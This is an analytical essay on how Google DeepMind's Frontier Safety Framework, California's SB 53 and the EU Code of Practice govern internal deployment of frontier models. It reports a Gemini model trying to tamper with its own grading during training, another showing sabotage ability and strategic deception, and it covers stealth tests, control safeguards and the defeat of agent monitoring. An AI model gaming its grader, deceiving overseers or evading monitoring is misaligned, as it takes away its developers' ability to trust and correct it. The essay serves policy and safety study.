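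A coding assistant is harder to classify. Most of its work is routine, such as fixing a web page or writing a test. But if engineers throughout Google use it, some of its code will end up in security systems and training software. Google could describe the deployment as general programming, which sounds low-risk, or say it includes building internal security infrastructure, which is one of the glossary's two examples. The first description would exempt a model that may write a large share of the company's code.

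The second description fits the definition better, because a release for many purposes includes the dangerous ones. Google could also split the deployment, restricting the assistant to ordinary code until the governance function approved its use on sensitive systems. That would be a sensible use of the new rule, but it would work only if technical controls enforced the restriction.

Google DeepMind could have required review for internal deployments that are either large-scale or high-risk. This would have added small, dangerous deployments without exempting large ones. But it would also have kept the vague term "large-scale" and given the governance function more harmless deployments to review.

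### What the new term leaves unclear

The definition depends heavily on the phrase "severe threat scenarios", which the glossary does not explain. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google DeepMind writes that it has developed specific scenarios for each type of risk, but it does not list them there. Employees with access to the scenarios may find the definition fairly precise, but outsiders have only the two examples to help them interpret it.

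Google DeepMind also leaves open how much of the research a model must do before its use counts as "automating ML R&D". Pistillo and colleagues describe a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the work under close human direction. Anthropic puts more than 90% of its work at or above that level. If automation begins there, almost all use of AI in a laboratory like Anthropic's would be high-risk. If AI has to lead the work, about a quarter would be high-risk, and if it has to work with full autonomy, there might be hardly any high-risk use yet.

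The broadest interpretation would send much everyday work to the governance function, and the narrowest would delay review until people had already given up control. Google DeepMind's example best fits a middle interpretation, in which the model does substantial research tasks and people check the results. That would include the 30 researchers and their agents, but Google could defend a narrower interpretation without contradicting its glossary.

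The same definition applies to internal review at the tracked capability level. This is odd because that level concerns significant harm, while the definition refers only to severe scenarios.

Version 3.1 still does not specify who classifies a deployment. The governance function decides whether the residual risk of a high-risk deployment is acceptable, but another team may decide which deployments it reviews. The old term had the same weakness. It may matter more now because a team can describe a deployment's purpose in many ways, whereas someone else can look up how many people have access.

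### Pipelines with no human user

The automated pipeline shows a different weakness in Google DeepMind's definitions of internal deployments, high-risk or not. They describe releases "restricted to Google employees", but in the pipeline a program calls the model and no employee uses it. Stix and colleagues anticipated this in 2025, when they wrote that AI systems could be the only user group for an internally deployed model.

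On a literal reading, Google has not released this model to employees or to anyone outside the company. The model would then be deployed neither internally nor externally, so the review would not apply to the pipeline or to an agent that another agent started.

A better reading of "restricted to Google employees" is that nobody outside Google has access, which is true of the pipeline. An employee also set it up and is responsible for it, even if nobody reads each decision. Most importantly, Google DeepMind gives automating ML R&D as an example of high-risk use. Complete automation would leave no human user, and it would make little sense to exempt a deployment from review for being fully automated when automation is what makes it dangerous.

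This reading is persuasive, but Google DeepMind could easily have made it explicit. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively for the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* uses nearly the same definition. Neither definition mentions employees, so both clearly include a pipeline. They also deal better with contractors, who may work inside Google every day without being employees.

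Even with that wording, the pipeline might not need a review. It selects training data for the next model, so Google could classify it as further development, which the rule exempts.

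## What the rule leaves out: training, limited use and misuse by insiders

Whether the automated pipeline is exempt depends on which model is under development. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind lists the conditions for accepting the risk of a model at an ML R&D CCL "for further development or deployment". This most naturally means further development of that same model. The model in the pipeline chooses data for a different model, so Google is using it rather than developing it, and the exemption should not apply. A model that chose data for its own next round of training would be harder to classify.

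The September 2025 rule also leaves out limited internal use, and all internal use of models that have reached only misuse CCLs.

### Further development

For a model at an ML R&D CCL, Google DeepMind requires adequate deployment mitigations "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development". Version 3.0 had the same exemption. A team can therefore keep training such a model indefinitely without a safety case.

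The security condition still applies. In version 3.0 it covered theft of the weights, and version 3.1 added protection against unauthorised changes to them. Google DeepMind also says it applies safety and security mitigations throughout a model's life, including during training. A training run therefore has safeguards, but the governance function does not have to judge whether they are good enough.

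Google DeepMind gives no reason for the exemption, but one practical reason is obvious. Its listed deployment mitigations for ML R&D include alignment training, and staff cannot show that this training worked until they have done it. If the governance function rejected a safety case, the remedy might be more training, which a ban on further development would prevent.

The rule's weakness is that a model can misbehave before anyone uses it. METR warned that AI agents might pursue unintended goals even during training or fine-tuning.

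It can also be hard to tell where development ends. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes development as the stage before tools are operational, and criticises AI laws for assuming, as product regulation does, that development and deployment happen at different times. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the two overlapping. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases.

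Version 3.1 is fairly clear about a case like Mythos. Its glossary allows "model" to mean a single checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, so releasing a checkpoint to Google's employees would be an internal deployment even if training continued. Only the trainee would be exempt in the Codex case, which also involves an assistant. But a team that wanted to avoid review could call early use "testing", and the glossary does not define further development. The boundary also matters in law, since *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the European Union's AI Act.

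### Models that act during training

In later training, the model often practises tasks such as fixing a bug. A program gives it the task and tools for running commands and editing files. A grader, usually another program, scores the result, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A model in training can therefore take the same actions as a deployed agent. The main difference is the consequences. Training normally takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the model's work isn't used after the grader scores it. A deployed agent's code may stay in Google's systems for years. This difference shrinks if the sandbox has a flaw or the tasks involve the live web or the company's real code.

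Training is more dangerous than deployment in one respect, because it can reinforce cheating. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so cheating successfully on one task does not make it more likely to cheat on the next. In training, a successful cheat earns a high score, and the software reinforces the behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts 10 million tasks, tries to tamper with the grader in one of every 100,000, and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts. It would make 100 attempts and be rewarded for 10 of them. Each reward makes further attempts more likely, though ten might have little effect.

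Google disclosed in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon had occasionally tried to tamper with its own grading during training, in a report accompanying Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model may only have found a shortcut to a high score, so the attempts do not show that it aims to escape human control. Google noticed them without a safety case review, which is a point in favour of its ordinary monitoring. But Google can report only the attempts it noticed, and the deployment review does not require anyone to decide whether training should continue after such a discovery.

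Security mitigations would not necessarily help. They keep unauthorised people and programs away from the weights, but when a model fools its grader, the authorised training software changes the weights in response.

The exemption for training is justified in a secure sandbox, which is different enough from deployment, but not on live systems, where the model's actions can do the same damage as a deployed agent's. Google DeepMind could have limited the exemption to training in which the model cannot affect anything outside the sandbox.

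### Limited internal use

Version 3.0 left out internal deployments that were not large-scale, and version 3.1 leaves out those that are not high-risk. Google DeepMind gives no direct reason for the first exclusion, though it does say that small, private deployments may pose much less risk. Small trials also provide evidence for a later safety case.

The size of a deployment is a poor measure of its risk when the users are powerful. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive and a few researchers keep an advanced system to themselves. Version 3.0 would probably have exempted this deployment because so few people use the system. Version 3.1 covers it if the group automates AI research, but may not if the group uses the system for political or commercial advantage.

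*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal users can sometimes change a system's basic instructions or its connections to other tools. A single employee with this access could direct the system towards a harmful goal, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. The paper also warns that several AI systems working together may behave in ways that none of them would alone. Even a trial with five users could therefore have wide effects if the model can call on other systems.

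The exclusion in version 3.1 has a different weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes high-stakes internal uses, including a system that studies users' behaviour, emotional responses and social connections to make a product more engaging. This use resembles neither of the glossary's examples of high-risk use. The framework covers only severe risks, and Google could argue that this use, though worrying, does not pose one. But Google DeepMind itself counts large-scale manipulation as a severe risk, so a system that influences what Google's users see might deserve a review.

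Neither version provides a lighter check for the deployments it leaves out. Stix and colleagues recommend setting each employee's level of access according to what they need and, potentially, their security clearance. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which internal uses they prohibit, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior those employees are. Either measure would take much less work than a safety case and would give Google a record to consult if a trial grew or its purpose changed.

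### Misuse levels and insiders

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required deployment mitigations for the misuse CCLs "only for external deployment, not further development", without mentioning internal deployment. Version 3.1 explicitly excludes it with the words "not internal deployment or further development". Google therefore doesn't have to do a deployment review before giving all its employees a model that provides serious help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, unless the model has also reached one of the ML R&D and misalignment levels.

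In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added the explanation that it considers the risk of insider misuse at these levels "effectively addressed by our baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions. It sees no need for additional mitigations "at this stage", though it monitors for future risks.

This position is reasonable for a small group of users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that companies accept weaker safeguards for internal systems partly because their users are not anonymous, and if employees misuse a model, Google can dismiss them or report them to the police.

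The argument is weaker for a company-wide release. The expected number of dangerous users is

number of employees with access × share who would misuse the model.

If one employee in 10,000 would misuse the model even after background checks, a figure invented for illustration, a release to 200 people would include 0.02 such employees on average, and a release to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would include more than 18. Background checks reduce the rate of misuse, but only access restrictions reduce the number of people who can use the model. Google DeepMind does not specify how tight those restrictions are, and a company-wide release would remove most of them.

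An internal model may also be easier to misuse than a public one, especially if Google gives employees a version trained never to refuse a request. METR warned that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that testing it after internal use has begun does not stop them. Background checks don't stop an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

Google DeepMind's security rules do address insiders. In version 3.1, it raised the recommended security for misuse CCLs from level 2 to a new "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The additional measures may include a dedicated insider risk team, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and a review of training data for signs of tampering. Security levels mainly concern theft or alteration of the weights, so this is consistent with Google DeepMind's statement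 that insider misuse needs no further mitigations. But an employee who wants help with an attack has little reason to steal the weights if the model will answer their questions at work.

Stix and colleagues found that the rules for biological agents, toxins, new chemicals and pesticides often limit who inside an organization can access these materials and how they can use them. Google's access restrictions may be just as strict, but its published description of them is too brief to tell.

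The misuse CCLs are also based on the assumption that the danger comes from a person. But a model that can greatly help with cyber attacks might also attack the systems it runs on. If the cyber CCL is the only one it has reached, it needs no safety case even when employees use it to build Google's security infrastructure, which is one of the glossary's examples of high-risk use. The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL could trigger a less demanding review, but only if the model has also reached that level. This gap is the most serious flaw in the exclusion, and Google DeepMind could fix it by requiring review of high-risk internal deployments at the cyber CCL as well.

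The ML R&D section of version 3.0 required a safety case for "each CCL the model has reached" before large-scale internal use. Read literally, this meant that a model at both an ML R&D CCL and the cyber CCL needed a safety case for the cyber CCL too, even though reaching the cyber CCL alone would not have required any internal review.

### One model through four stages

A hypothetical example shows how the exclusions work together. Google starts pre-training a model in January. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In May, 40 researchers begin a trial in which the model designs and runs AI experiments. In July, Google gives all employees a version that answers questions and drafts documents but cannot act on company systems. Google launches the model publicly in October.

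In the example's first case, the model is at ML R&D acceleration level 1, and in the second it is only at the cyber CCL. Both cases assume that staff know the model's level from the start, although in practice they might not assess it until shortly before the launch.

| Stage | ML R&D level, version 3.0 | ML R&D level, version 3.1 | Cyber level, version 3.0 | Cyber level, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
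| Pre-training (January) | Security only | Security only | Security only | Security only |
| Research trial (May) | Security only | Safety case | Security only | Security and baseline controls |
| Company-wide assistant (July) | Safety case | Security only | Security only | Security and baseline controls |
| Public launch (October) | Safety case | Safety case | Safety case | Safety case |

"Safety case" means the governance function must approve a safety case before the stage begins. Security applies at every stage, including those that need a safety case.

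For the ML R&D model, the two versions give opposite results in May and July. Version 3.0 exempts the May trial because it is small, but version 3.1 requires a review because the model automates AI research. In July, version 3.0 requires a review of the assistant because the deployment is large, while version 3.1 exempts it because its use is probably not high-risk. If employees could also use the assistant to write training code, version 3.1 would require a review.

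The first mandatory review of the ML R&D model therefore comes in July under version 3.0 and in May under version 3.1. Under either version, the first mandatory review of the cyber model comes in October, after every employee has had access for three months. If Google cancelled the launch and kept the model for internal use, the review would never take place.

Version 3.1 makes the safety case harder to write. Staff writing it in April have no record from a research trial, because the trial cannot start until the case is approved. They could rely on sandbox tests, or begin with a trial that is not high-risk, such as having the model comment on experiments that people have designed.

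### The costs of an earlier review

A full safety case at every stage would slow research considerably. The outside review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case and Anthropic's pilot sabotage report each took months. A training run can produce many checkpoints, and most of them never reach a user. Google DeepMind cites "substantial innovation costs" as a reason not to recommend security above level 3 for acceleration level 1. It may have exempted further development for similar reasons.

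Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that complex tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They still consider the burden manageable, and suggest that developers report results for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The burden is therefore a good reason not to require a safety case for every checkpoint, but it doesn't justify requiring no check at all.

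Researchers also cannot judge how a model behaves as an agent without letting it act. This justifies short trials under close supervision, but not months of ordinary work on the company's code, where any evidence about safety is a by-product.

The continuing security measures are the best part of the defence, but they do little about a model that misuses access its developers have given it.

A later review may come too late to prevent that kind of harm. During the May trial, which version 3.0 exempts, the ML R&D model in the example could sabotage safety research or, as Charnock and colleagues warn, poison the training data of later models. The July review would cover wider deployment of the model, and reviewers might not examine the code and data it had already produced.

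There is some evidence that a company's ordinary internal controls can have weaknesses its own staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security for AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Google's controls may be better, and a skilled human tester's success does not prove a model could do the same. Still, Rein's findings are a reason for someone independent to test Google's baseline controls before the company relies on them in place of a review.

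Other industries check products during development without halting it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial plans and results to their regulator before and during testing. Google could require a short approval before a model in training gets access to live systems, and leave the full safety case for later. Charnock and colleagues suggest the share of training pipeline changes reviewed by a human expert as a useful measure for such a check.

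METR recommended that companies act even earlier, by forecasting the capabilities of future models and not developing any that their safeguards could not handle. Such forecasts are uncertain, but in the example Google would have had to make one before January, while it could still change its plans for the model.

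## Whether the review has been used: the Gemini reports

Google does not appear to have publicly reported a safety case review for any internal deployment. The rule may not have applied yet, because it requires a review only for a model that has reached an ML R&D CCL, and nothing in Google's published results since September 2025 suggests that a Gemini model has done so.

The table lists the main Gemini models in order of publication. It leaves out the smaller Flash-Lite models and those made for images, audio or robots.

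| Model | Published | Google's position on the ML R&D CCLs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Neither reached | Its own assessment, under version 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Results for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Neither reached | Its own assessment, under version 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
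| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Neither reached | Its own assessment, under version 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Refers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash assessment | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | No significant end-to-end acceleration; humans still involved | Its own assessment, under version 3.1 |

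### Gemini 3 Pro and sabotage during internal use

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out two months after the rule. To assess the ML R&D levels, staff used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. They left out two tasks that need internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. Its combined score was "substantially below the alert threshold".

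RE-Bench measures how well a model can do research tasks by itself, so the result bears most directly on the automation level. For acceleration level 1, Google DeepMind argued that a model with a low score on a narrow part of researchers' work is unlikely to speed up AI progress as a whole, and inferred that Gemini 3 Pro was "not yet capable" of doing so substantially.

Staff judged acceleration level 1 by what the model could do, although the definition refers to what a model "has been used" to do. This makes the circularity problem less serious, because staff can run a benchmark before anyone uses the model widely. But benchmark results can substitute for evidence of use only while scores are low. Google DeepMind gave no figure for how much its own research had sped up, though the framework allows such a figure as evidence.

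According to the report, outside testers, whom Google DeepMind did not name, also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research it was carrying out. They found it better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models but inconsistent at complex, multi-step attempts. They judged it unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm autonomously in this way "during internal deployment", and Google's own experts agreed.

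A safety case for internal use would need evidence like this, but it would also need an argument about a particular deployment. Google DeepMind reported the finding only as part of its capability assessment. It did not say whether the testing took place before employees began using the model.

The outside testers also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts still thought severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges.

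At the end of the report, Google DeepMind writes that the decision to launch was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes". This approval concerned the launch of a model below every CCL, so it is not evidence of a safety case review for internal use.

### The models between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives an average RE-Bench score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Scores are relative to a human-written solution, so a score above 1 means the model did better than the human solution. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

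Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold but did not give the threshold as a number, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to it. A commentary on the release, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, criticized Google for publishing only a quick summary of the framework's tests it had run.

For several of the Flash models, Google DeepMind relied on results for an earlier or larger model. This is reasonable when the new model is weaker, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says Gemini 3 Flash is. It is harder to defend for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, against 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a test of long software engineering tasks, it scored 49% against 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind nevertheless found no "material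 increases in performance" in the areas its framework covers, and used the older model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) makes the same argument for a model it describes as excelling "at agents and coding".

The conclusion was probably still correct. Google DeepMind assessed the next model separately in August, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) places that model below the alert threshold for the ML R&D levels. The model could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human help. It also fell short of the stealth and situational awareness TCL, the lower threshold for models that might evade basic oversight. It could detect when it was being tested but could not get around the test's restrictions. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers to this assessment.

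The cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash do not mention use by Google's own staff.

### Gemini 4 Argon

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu announced the model on September 30 as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was releasing it only to a limited group for the time being. The model was a large advance on Google's earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points on an index of general ability, compared with 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

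Google published its safety report in October. In a section on ML R&D risks, Google DeepMind presents two findings:

1. "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D."
2. Some components of that work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

The first finding implies that Argon had not reached acceleration level 1. "End-to-end" presumably refers to the whole research process, from an idea to a better model. AI could make some steps much faster without speeding up the whole process if people or computing power limited the other steps. The second finding implies that Argon was below the automation level, which requires full automation.

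Both findings describe the state of AI research, whereas Google DeepMind relied on a benchmark score for Gemini 3 Pro. The change fits the definition of acceleration level 1 better. It also makes the result depend more on judgement, because someone has to decide how much acceleration is "significant".

Argon came closer to the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. After Argon passed 14 of 15 challenges, Google reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Gemini 3 Pro had solved four of 15 challenges in the same two areas. If the two sets of challenges were the same, the success rate rose from 27% to 93% in eleven months.

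This result undermines the reassurance that Google's experts gave about Gemini 3 Pro. They had discounted its tendency to deceive because the model lacked the skill to do serious harm. For Argon, Google would have to argue that the model is unlikely to attempt such harm or that the company's safeguards would stop it.

The report's structure suggests that Google DeepMind addressed both points. The report includes an alignment assessment, which covers cheating and overreach, and a section on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model is misaligned. A "holistic assessment" of loss of control risks appears between the ML R&D findings and the alignment assessment. It is about eleven pages long, and roughly three of those pages set out key assumptions.

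### What version 3.1 required for Argon

Google's duties before high-risk internal use of Argon depended on which capability levels the model had reached.

| Level | Google's position on Argon | Requirement before high-risk internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Could not rule it out | The governance function must find the residual risk acceptable |
| ML R&D CCLs | Findings imply that it reached neither | No safety case |
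| Biological and cyber CCLs | Prepared safety cases | No deployment review; baseline controls apply |

The requirement at the TCL was the strongest of these for internal use. The holistic assessment of loss of control is probably one of the periodic assessments that Google DeepMind requires at this level. If so, it should cover Argon's use inside Google as well as by customers.

The TCL requirement applies only if Google treats a level it cannot rule out as one the model has reached, which it probably does. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind said that when it cannot rule out a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies mitigations. Doing the same for the ML R&D levels would let Google act on an uncertain result without waiting for proof of acceleration.

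Version 3.1 requires a safety case only when a model reaches a CCL. If Argon reached neither ML R&D CCL, Google could let employees use it to automate AI research without writing a safety case, provided that the governance function had accepted the residual risk. Google would have complied with the framework even though Argon had passed nearly every challenge in stealth and situational awareness.

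The biological and cyber safety cases do not change this, because the misuse levels do not trigger a review of internal use. They do suggest that Google now prepares safety cases for its most capable models and so has experience it could use for an internal one, although a case about misuse by customers would leave out most questions about sabotage by the model.

Google may have voluntarily prepared a safety case for Argon's internal use. Phuong and colleagues wrote one about Gemini 2.5 Pro before any rule required it, so the lack of a published review doesn't mean no review took place.

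### What outsiders cannot see

Employees almost certainly used Argon before Google announced it, if only to test it. The public dates do not show when that use began, when it expanded to real research, or when staff did the risk assessment. They may have finished the assessment only in time for the report's publication in October, or months earlier, before any high-risk use.

The order matters because Google DeepMind's second finding suggests that AI was already doing part of the company's research. If Argon did some of that work, its use was probably high-risk, and the governance function should have accepted the risk beforehand. Google does not appear to have published the date of any such decision or the date the work began. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic has disclosed somewhat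 more about its Mythos model, including a 24-hour alignment review before the model was used more widely as an agent inside the company.

Google DeepMind has a general argument for why a model might be safe to use before its own assessment. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, it describes a "safety buffer": if one model stays below the alert threshold for a CCL, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular test will not reach that CCL. On this reasoning, the August result for Gemini 3.7 Flash would also cover an unreleased model that employees were using in September.

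The buffer depends on each model being only moderately better than the last one tested, and Argon was a large step up. The stealth results illustrate how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. Google found in August that Gemini 3.7 Flash had not reached the stealth TCL, but two months later it could not conclude the same about Argon. This does not contradict the model card's argument, which concerns CCLs.

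A model that Google never releases would be even harder to follow. Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models' for coding* (May 2026) reported that a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June. In late November, Google DeepMind's index of its published model cards, *Model cards*, still had no entry for it. Artificial Analysis treated Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's last model above the Flash class before Argon, which also suggests that Gemini 3.5 Pro was never released.

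Google may have abandoned or renamed the model. It may also have kept it for its own staff, though there is no public evidence of that. If it did, no launch would have prompted the scheduled assessment or a model card. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* web page directs readers to its safety reports for "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans". Those reports accompany released models, so the public has the least information about models that only Google's employees use.

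## What law and other developers require before internal use

Google DeepMind wrote the September 2025 rule and can change it. Two outside texts also address a developer's use of its own models: California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Both cover some of the uses that Google's rule leaves out, and SB 53 may have made the rule legally enforceable, but neither lets an outsider approve or block an internal deployment in advance.

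### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which Google easily exceeds. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, and two of them concern internal use:

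- **Review before extensive use.** The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally".
- **Risk from internal use.** The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law does not define "extensively internally" or "internal use". "Extensively internally" is as vague as "large-scale" was in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. "Internal use" has no size condition, so it plausibly includes a trial with five employees. It also includes misuse by staff, because the law lists expert help with a biological weapon among the catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind says in version 3.1 that baseline controls deal with insider misuse. This could serve as its answer to the requirement,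 although the company does not present it that way.

Both provisions require a description but set no standard for the review. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The duty to comply is stronger because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). From that date, Google could break state law as well as its own policy by deploying a model without a required safety case.

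SB 53 would apply to a breach of the Frontier Safety Framework only if the framework is the document Google relies on under that law and the breach concerns catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The definition requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This covers a model that escapes during internal research but not one that only makes AI research dangerously fast, so Google could argue that part of its ML R&D rule goes beyond what the law enforces.

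The rule's vague wording would also make a breach hard to prove. Under version 3.0, the Attorney General would have had to show that a deployment was "large scale". A breach of version 3.1 would be easier to prove because it depends on whether employees use a model to automate AI research, although the boundary of that use is unclear.

### What California learns about internal use

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Google would have to send them even for a model it never releases, so state officials may know about deployments that the public does not.

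The summaries are confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not require one.

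Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and the reporting form must include a question about whether internal use was involved. Even without injury or damage, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Gemini 4 Argon's attempts to tamper with its own grading are similar but milder, and they probably don't show that increase in risk.

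SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law, they may tell the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Under Google's rule, the governance function is unnamed and its decisions are unpublished, so an employee who knew that a team had avoided review might be the only person able to report it. This protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

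### The European Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as signatories.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so any use by Google's own employees counts. Signatories commit to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks, roughly its large-scale risks to the public, are acceptable. These include biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, a risk the chapter links to models "autonomously creating or improving AI models".

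As written, this commitment covers most of what Google's rule leaves out: training, small trials, and internal use of a model that has reached only a misuse CCL. But it is much weaker than Google's rule on timing, because signatories must complete a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", which may be months after employees start using it.

Before then, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model. Google could choose the day a model first reaches its research staff or first gains write access to training code. Either would fix the scheduling problem in Google DeepMind's framework, which places the main assessment before external deployment rather than before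 internal use, but the Code does not require Google to choose either.

Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report has to cover several things that Google does not appear to have published about Argon:

- how the company has used the model, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models"
- how it decided to proceed with development, release or use
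- why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold

The last item resembles a safety case with an expiry condition, and Google DeepMind's process has no such condition. But the AI Office receives the report too late to influence internal use before release.

The Code also requires a signatory's framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The Code accepts, for example, giving oversight to a board committee and risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Google DeepMind's public framework names no such people. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so European officials may know more about the governance function than the public does.

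Suppose Google lets its own researchers use a model at acceleration level 1 throughout 2027 and never releases it. Google would have to follow its own framework, send California summaries of its internal risk assessments, and run the Code's lighter evaluations. It would not have to produce the Code's full assessment and model report or California's public report, because the events that trigger those requirements would never occur.

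### The unexplained switch to "high-risk"

SB 53 and the Code both have rules for changing a framework, as Google DeepMind did in April 2026 when it replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material modification to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Code requires each update to have a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The list of changes in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework does not mention the new wording.

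That does not establish a breach of either. Google could argue that the new term only clarified the old one, or it may have given regulators a fuller explanation in private. The first argument is weak, because the switch probably exempted some company-wide assistants from review and extended it to small teams that automate research, which is hard to call an immaterial change.

### Which came first

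The dates allow for legal influence on the September 2025 rule but do not prove it.

The European Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, and Google DeepMind published the rule on September 22. The September 5 version of SB 53 already included the phrase about using a model "extensively internally", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state Senate gave the bill final approval on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the governor signed it on September 29, a week after the rule.

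Google DeepMind could therefore have read both texts in nearly final form. Its rule closely resembles SB 53, since both provide for a review of safeguards before wide internal use. The main evidence that it did not simply copy SB 53 is that its rule is narrower. SB 53 applies to every kind of catastrophic risk, whereas Google DeepMind extended internal review only to the ML R&D levels and left out biological and cyber misuse. A company writing mainly to satisfy California would have had little reason to leave those risks out. In January, METR had also asked for tests before widespread internal use, so legislators and Google DeepMind may have drawn on the same ideas.

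### The White House accord

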